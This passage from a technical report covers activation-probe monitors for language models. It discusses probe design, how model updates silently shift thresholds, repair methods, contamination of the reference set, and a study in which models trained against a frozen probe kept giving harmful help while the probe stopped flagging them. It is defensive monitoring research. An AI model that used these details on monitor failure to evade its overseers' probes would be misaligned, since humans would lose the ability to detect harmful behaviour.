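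Results for larger agents are mixed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations and used them to detect hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a test environment for software agents. On most of the larger models, the four kinds had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, the linear probes reached 0.89, small neural networks 0.94, and the two most complex designs 0.98.

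Only the increase from 0.89 to 0.94 isolates the effect of non-linearity, because the linear probes and the small networks use activations from the same token and layers. The two designs that reached 0.98 also combined information from many tokens. One is a small transformer, and the other uses the covariance of activations across tokens, so it can respond to products of activation entries that an average would miss.

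Linear monitors usually need fewer labels. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test their polynomials on small datasets, but they expect that both polynomials and neural networks would need stronger regularisation on them. With a few hundred examples, a flexible probe can fit many more accidental patterns than a linear one. A linear probe can also overfit when activations have thousands of entries, but restricting the number of PLS components limits this.

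Saving computation is a weaker argument for linear probes. On Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the fifth-order polynomial has about 1.4 million, but the model itself has 27 billion, so either probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model. Kernel PLS with a large training set takes more computation, especially if the monitor scores every token.

A linear score is also easier to inspect, because the operator can compare its single weight vector with known directions, such as those for length or language. A non-linear probe has no such vector, but its score can still replace the behaviour score on the control chart. The T² and residual charts can keep using the PLS components.

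An intermediate option is to add squares and products of a few component scores. Five components give only 15 extra features. These can capture a curve within the space PLS has already found, but they can't solve the four-point problem, where PLS finds no components. The operator could instead form squares and products from principal components, which don't depend on the labels. The first 20 would give 210 features.

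An operator can check whether a non-linear probe is worth the extra complexity by fitting it and a linear probe to the same examples, then comparing their detection rates at the same false-positive rate. The test should use families of examples absent from the training data, since a non-linear probe may gain most of its advantage on data similar to its training examples, as the polynomial did on Qwen.

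## Does the monitor stay valid when the model is updated?

An operator fits the projection and the control limits to one version of a model. A new version computes different activations from the same text, so the scores can shift even if users' requests don't change. The effect of an update is easier to isolate than drift in user traffic, because the operator can run the same stored prompts through both versions and compare the results.

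### How an update moves the scores

Suppose behaviour scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A limit of 2.33 then has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 75% of harmful cases. The table shows what happens after various updates if the operator keeps that limit.

| Effect of the update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
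|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| All scores stretch by a factor of 1.25 | 3.1% | 87% | 0.983 |
| All scores stretch by 1.25, then rise by 0.5 | 7.2% | 94% | 0.983 |
| The difference between the classes rotates by 30° | 1.0% | 61% | 0.967 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when they all shift or stretch together. Rotation changes the order. After a 30-degree turn, the old weight vector captures only cos 30°, or 87%, of the difference between the classes. The last row assumes the harmless average and the spread stay the same, but a real update can change everything at once.

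Rotation may do less damage in practice than this calculation suggests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from those base models. The reasoning models had been trained on a stronger model's output. The difference between the class means rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone.

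However, updates don't always preserve the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, label, layer, update and training sample. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced the AUROC by a median of at most 0.006. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, reduced it by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Over all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

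### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how the false-positive rate changes when the model is updated. They studied 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. In each case they fitted five logistic-regression probes to averaged activations from labelled prompts, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced the model with its updated version. They repeated the measurement over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

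The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows seven of the cases.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
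|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
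| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first ratio is 17.4 instead of about 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.

The last row is the most worrying for safety because detection fell by half, and the only outward sign would have been fewer alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for good news. In the ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled, detection also rose, so the downside was extra work for reviewers and more interruptions for users. In one severe case, at a single layer of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts before the move from base to chat and 48% after it.

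A looser target for the false-positive rate reduces the relative change but doesn't remove it. With a threshold set for 5%, the rate at least doubled in five cases and fell by more than half in one.

Shire and Kim ran the tests in two phases. In the first, nearly all the updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the second, nearly all the updates started from a model that already had chat training, and the rate at least doubled or halved in 3 of 9. The phases are not directly comparable, so these results don't show that later updates are safer. The first phase used raw prompts and averaged over all tokens, while the second generally used each model's chat format and averaged over the user's tokens only. The phases also used different data, and only the second selected its updates by a rule fixed in advance.

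The choice of tokens matters. When Shire and Kim used the last token in the second phase and chose the layer again to suit it, no update doubled the false-positive rate. One of the two updates that had doubled it before now cut it by at least half.

In a smaller experiment that held more factors constant, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for the same number of steps on either general instructions from Alpaca or one of two safety datasets. The error in the false-positive rate, on a logarithmic scale, was five to seven times as large after safety training as after Alpaca training. Training for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that shared no prompts with the test data, raised the false-positive rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for Alpaca. Safety training may have moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, but each fine-tuned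 model came from a single training run.

### The two-moment model and a check without labels

Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of the damage. If these change from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, Shire and Kim's *two-moment model* moves each old score s to

μ₁ + (s − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. They registered their predictions for the second phase before seeing its scores. In 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, the model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

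That figure includes many combinations in which the false-positive rate barely moved. In the 22 combinations where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was accurate in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allows only a shift. The model uses the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains, so it doesn't forecast that rate.

An operator can turn the same idea into a check that needs no new labels. The updated model processes the stored harmless prompts, and the operator computes

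G = P(Z > (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z > (T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold and Z is a standard normal variable. G estimates how many times larger the false-positive rate has become, and the check gives a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the update in the first table that stretches the scores and then raises them, G is 7.2.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

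| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| G is at least 2 or at most 0.5 | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold doubles or halves | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which Shire and Kim built from Duan's criteria, does so badly because it tests the ranking, which rarely changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too sensitive, because it also responds to changes that don't affect the threshold.

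Counting the scores above the threshold works about as well as G and doesn't require the normal approximation. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate, the count is noisy because only about ten scores lie above the threshold. G uses all 1,000 scores but assumes a distribution that real scores may not follow. With several thousand stored prompts, counting is probably the better choice.

### Repairs in order of cost

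A PLS monitor has more parts to update than the probes in these studies. The table lists four repairs, ordered from least to most effort, and the parts each one changes.

| Repair | What the operator recomputes | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the limits | The limits for the behaviour score, T² and SPE, preferably with the reference mean and covariance and the mean residual | Stored harmless prompts |
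| Restandardise | The centring means and any standard deviations, then everything in the first row | Stored prompts from both classes, in the original proportions |
| Realign | A map from new activations to old ones, then everything in the first row | Activations of the same prompts from both versions |
| Refit | Everything, including directions, loadings and coefficients | Labelled examples and their new activations |

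*Resetting the limits* means running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the limits again, as at the start. In the nine cases of the first phase, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores, and the prompts must still resemble harmless traffic. A reset may not restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

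*Restandardising* keeps the monitor's weights but replaces the mean and standard deviation of each activation dimension with values from the updated model. The new values must come from an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, because the original values did. With that mix, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When the new values came from ordinary traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than leaving the monitor unchanged in eight of nine cases.

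In the numerical example, the centre of a balanced training set is at 1.5, halfway between the two classes. If the operator subtracts the harmless average instead, every score rises by 1.5 and the false-positive rate goes from 1% to about 20%. The reference mean for T², however, should describe harmless cases only, so the operator must estimate the two means from different sets of prompts.

*Realigning* fits a matrix A that maps the new version's activations to the old version's, using pairs of activations, one from each version. It needs no labels. In Duan's tests, 111 of 216 combinations needed fixing, and realignment fixed them all. A combination counted as fixed if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

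The old threshold may still fail after realignment. When Shire and Kim fitted the map by ridge regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, compared with 13 of 27 when they restricted the map to rotations and reflections. An operator who realigns must therefore still reset the limits. Realignment adds little computation for the behaviour score, since β · (Ax) equals (Aᵀβ) · x and the map can become part of the weight vector, but the residual chart needs the whole mapped activation.

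*Refitting* the projection is the most thorough repair. In 42 combinations that Duan checked, a retrained probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If the labels describe the input, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, the operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model. If they describe the model's conduct, such as deception or refusal, the old labels may be wrong because the new version may respond differently to the same prompt.

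### The residual chart after an update

Of the three charts, the residual chart is probably the most sensitive to a model update, because SPE adds up small changes in thousands of dimensions. Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning on Alpaca barely affected the probe's threshold, but after 400 steps the average harmless activation had moved a total distance of 16 standard deviations, or the equivalent of about 0.25 standard deviations in each of 4,096 dimensions. Almost none of this movement was along the probe's direction, so most of it would probably appear in the residual.

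If the dimensions varied independently, a shift of this size would push about two thirds of harmless cases above an SPE limit set to flag 1% of them. Real dimensions are correlated, which would probably make the effect smaller, but nobody appears to have measured the actual effect.

Resetting the SPE limit removes these false alarms but can make the chart less sensitive if the loadings are out of date. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the two PLS components covered the first two dimensions, and the third had a variance of 0.25, which gave a 1% SPE limit of 1.66. Suppose an update rotates the first dimension, with its variance of 4, by 30 degrees towards the third. The old loadings no longer account for all of this variation, and about 24% of harmless cases now exceed the limit. Resetting the limit raises it to about 7.9, so an activation with an SPE of 4, which used to raise an alarm,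 now passes. Only new loadings or an accurate realignment would restore the original sensitivity.

### Recursive PLS

*Recursive PLS* updates the projection as labelled examples arrive, without storing and refitting all the earlier data. It works because PLS uses the data only through their means and covariances, which are easy to update. For a new activation x with label y, and a weight η between 0 and 1, the updates are

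m ← (1 − η)m + ηx,
ȳ ← (1 − η)ȳ + ηy,
r ← (1 − η)r + ηxy.

The covariance between the activations and the label is c = r − mȳ, and the first PLS direction is c scaled to length 1. Later components also need the covariance matrix of the activations, which the operator can update in the same way.

*Online Supervised Dimension Reduction with Random Features* (Yao and Xiong, 2026) gives the t-th example a weight of 1/t, so all past examples have equal influence. This weighting is unsuitable after a model update because the old model's activations would never drop out. With a constant weight of 0.01, the influence of old examples halves about every 69 examples.

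Some methods save time by slightly adjusting the old directions at each step instead of recomputing them. Yao and Xiong warn that these directions can be inaccurate even when they score well on the criterion being maximised. With a two-class label, a direction that reaches 97% of the maximum can still be 10 degrees from the best one.

Recursive PLS suits gradual change, such as the aging of equipment in a chemical plant. A model update changes activations suddenly, and averaging the two versions' activations would for a time describe neither version. The operator can also run last month's prompts through the new model, whereas a plant can't repeat last month's production on new equipment. Refitting on stored examples is therefore the more natural choice for a scheduled update. Whether the fit is recursive or fresh, new directions change the component scores and residuals, so the operator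 also has to recompute the T² covariance and all the limits.

### When the reference set absorbs the behaviour

Stored prompts gradually become less like current traffic, so an operator may want to refresh the reference set from live requests. But live requests may include the behaviour the monitor should detect. In the numerical example, if 5% of the new reference cases are harmful and the operator sets the limit at the 99th percentile of the whole set, the limit rises from 2.33 to about 3.85 and detection falls from 75% to 20%.

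Shire and Kim found a similar effect with a repair that sets the threshold at the same rank in new traffic as it had in old traffic. The repair worked well when both samples were 1% harmful. When the new sample was 5% harmful, the monitor became less sensitive. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection was only 21% to 32%.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, studied the same problem in industrial control systems, using a statistic equal to half of T². On a recording from a water-treatment test plant that contains a ten-hour attack, one detector had an AUROC of 0.814 with a fixed reference and 0.771 when they refitted the reference every hour to a moving 12-hour window. Pausing the refits while alarms were frequent raised the AUROC to 0.802, which recovered most of the loss.

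Never updating the reference can also make detection worse. Over 15 combinations of detector and dataset, Shi and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 0.751 with a fixed reference, 0.759 when they always updated it with such pauses, and 0.809 when they updated it only where the typical statistic had risen far above its expected level. They chose where to update after seeing the whole recording, which a live monitor can't do, and the rule didn't transfer reliably to a set of short batch processes. None of the data came from language models.

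A cautious operator would keep the old reference set, add only cases from a random sample that people have reviewed, and compare the old and new limits before switching. Anyone who can add cases could also contaminate the set deliberately, so the operator should control access to it.

### Training the model against its probe

Developers sometimes update a model specifically to change the monitored activations. For example, they can penalise the model during training whenever a probe scores its activations as harmful or dishonest. The usual objection is that the model may learn to evade the probe without changing its behaviour, which would leave the developer with the same behaviour and a monitor that no longer detects it.

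*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on three models. Two of them, a version of Llama 3 8B stripped of its refusals and Mistral 7B, readily answered harmful requests. The third, Qwen3 14B, served for tests of honesty. At each step the model wrote responses, and the probe gave every token a score z, with positive values indicating harm or dishonesty. The penalty for each token was

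max(0, 1 + z),

which is zero only when the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to those of the original.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Their activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted in the same direction across the probe's fixed boundary. In this extreme case of the shift shown in the first table, a fixed limit detects nothing even though the two classes are still separable.

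Refitting the probe after each training step worked much better. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and Qwen's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. General ability stayed close to its original level. As the models changed, the refitted harmfulness probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees.

Harmfulness and dishonesty also remained detectable by new linear probes fitted after training. For harmfulness, the probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

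These results show that a developer can fit a new monitor after training a model against probes. They don't show that the old monitor keeps working or that training against probes is safe, and they don't include false-positive rates at a threshold set in advance. The main test used labelled responses from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained models still represent harmful text differently from harmless text. It doesn't show that a probe would catch the harmful responses these models still write.

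The training was short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. Stronger optimisation could give a different result. The training also changed behaviour imperfectly. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, but they often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request as harmless. An operator whose model has had this kind of training should fit a new monitor, set new limits, and test it on labelled responses from the updated model.
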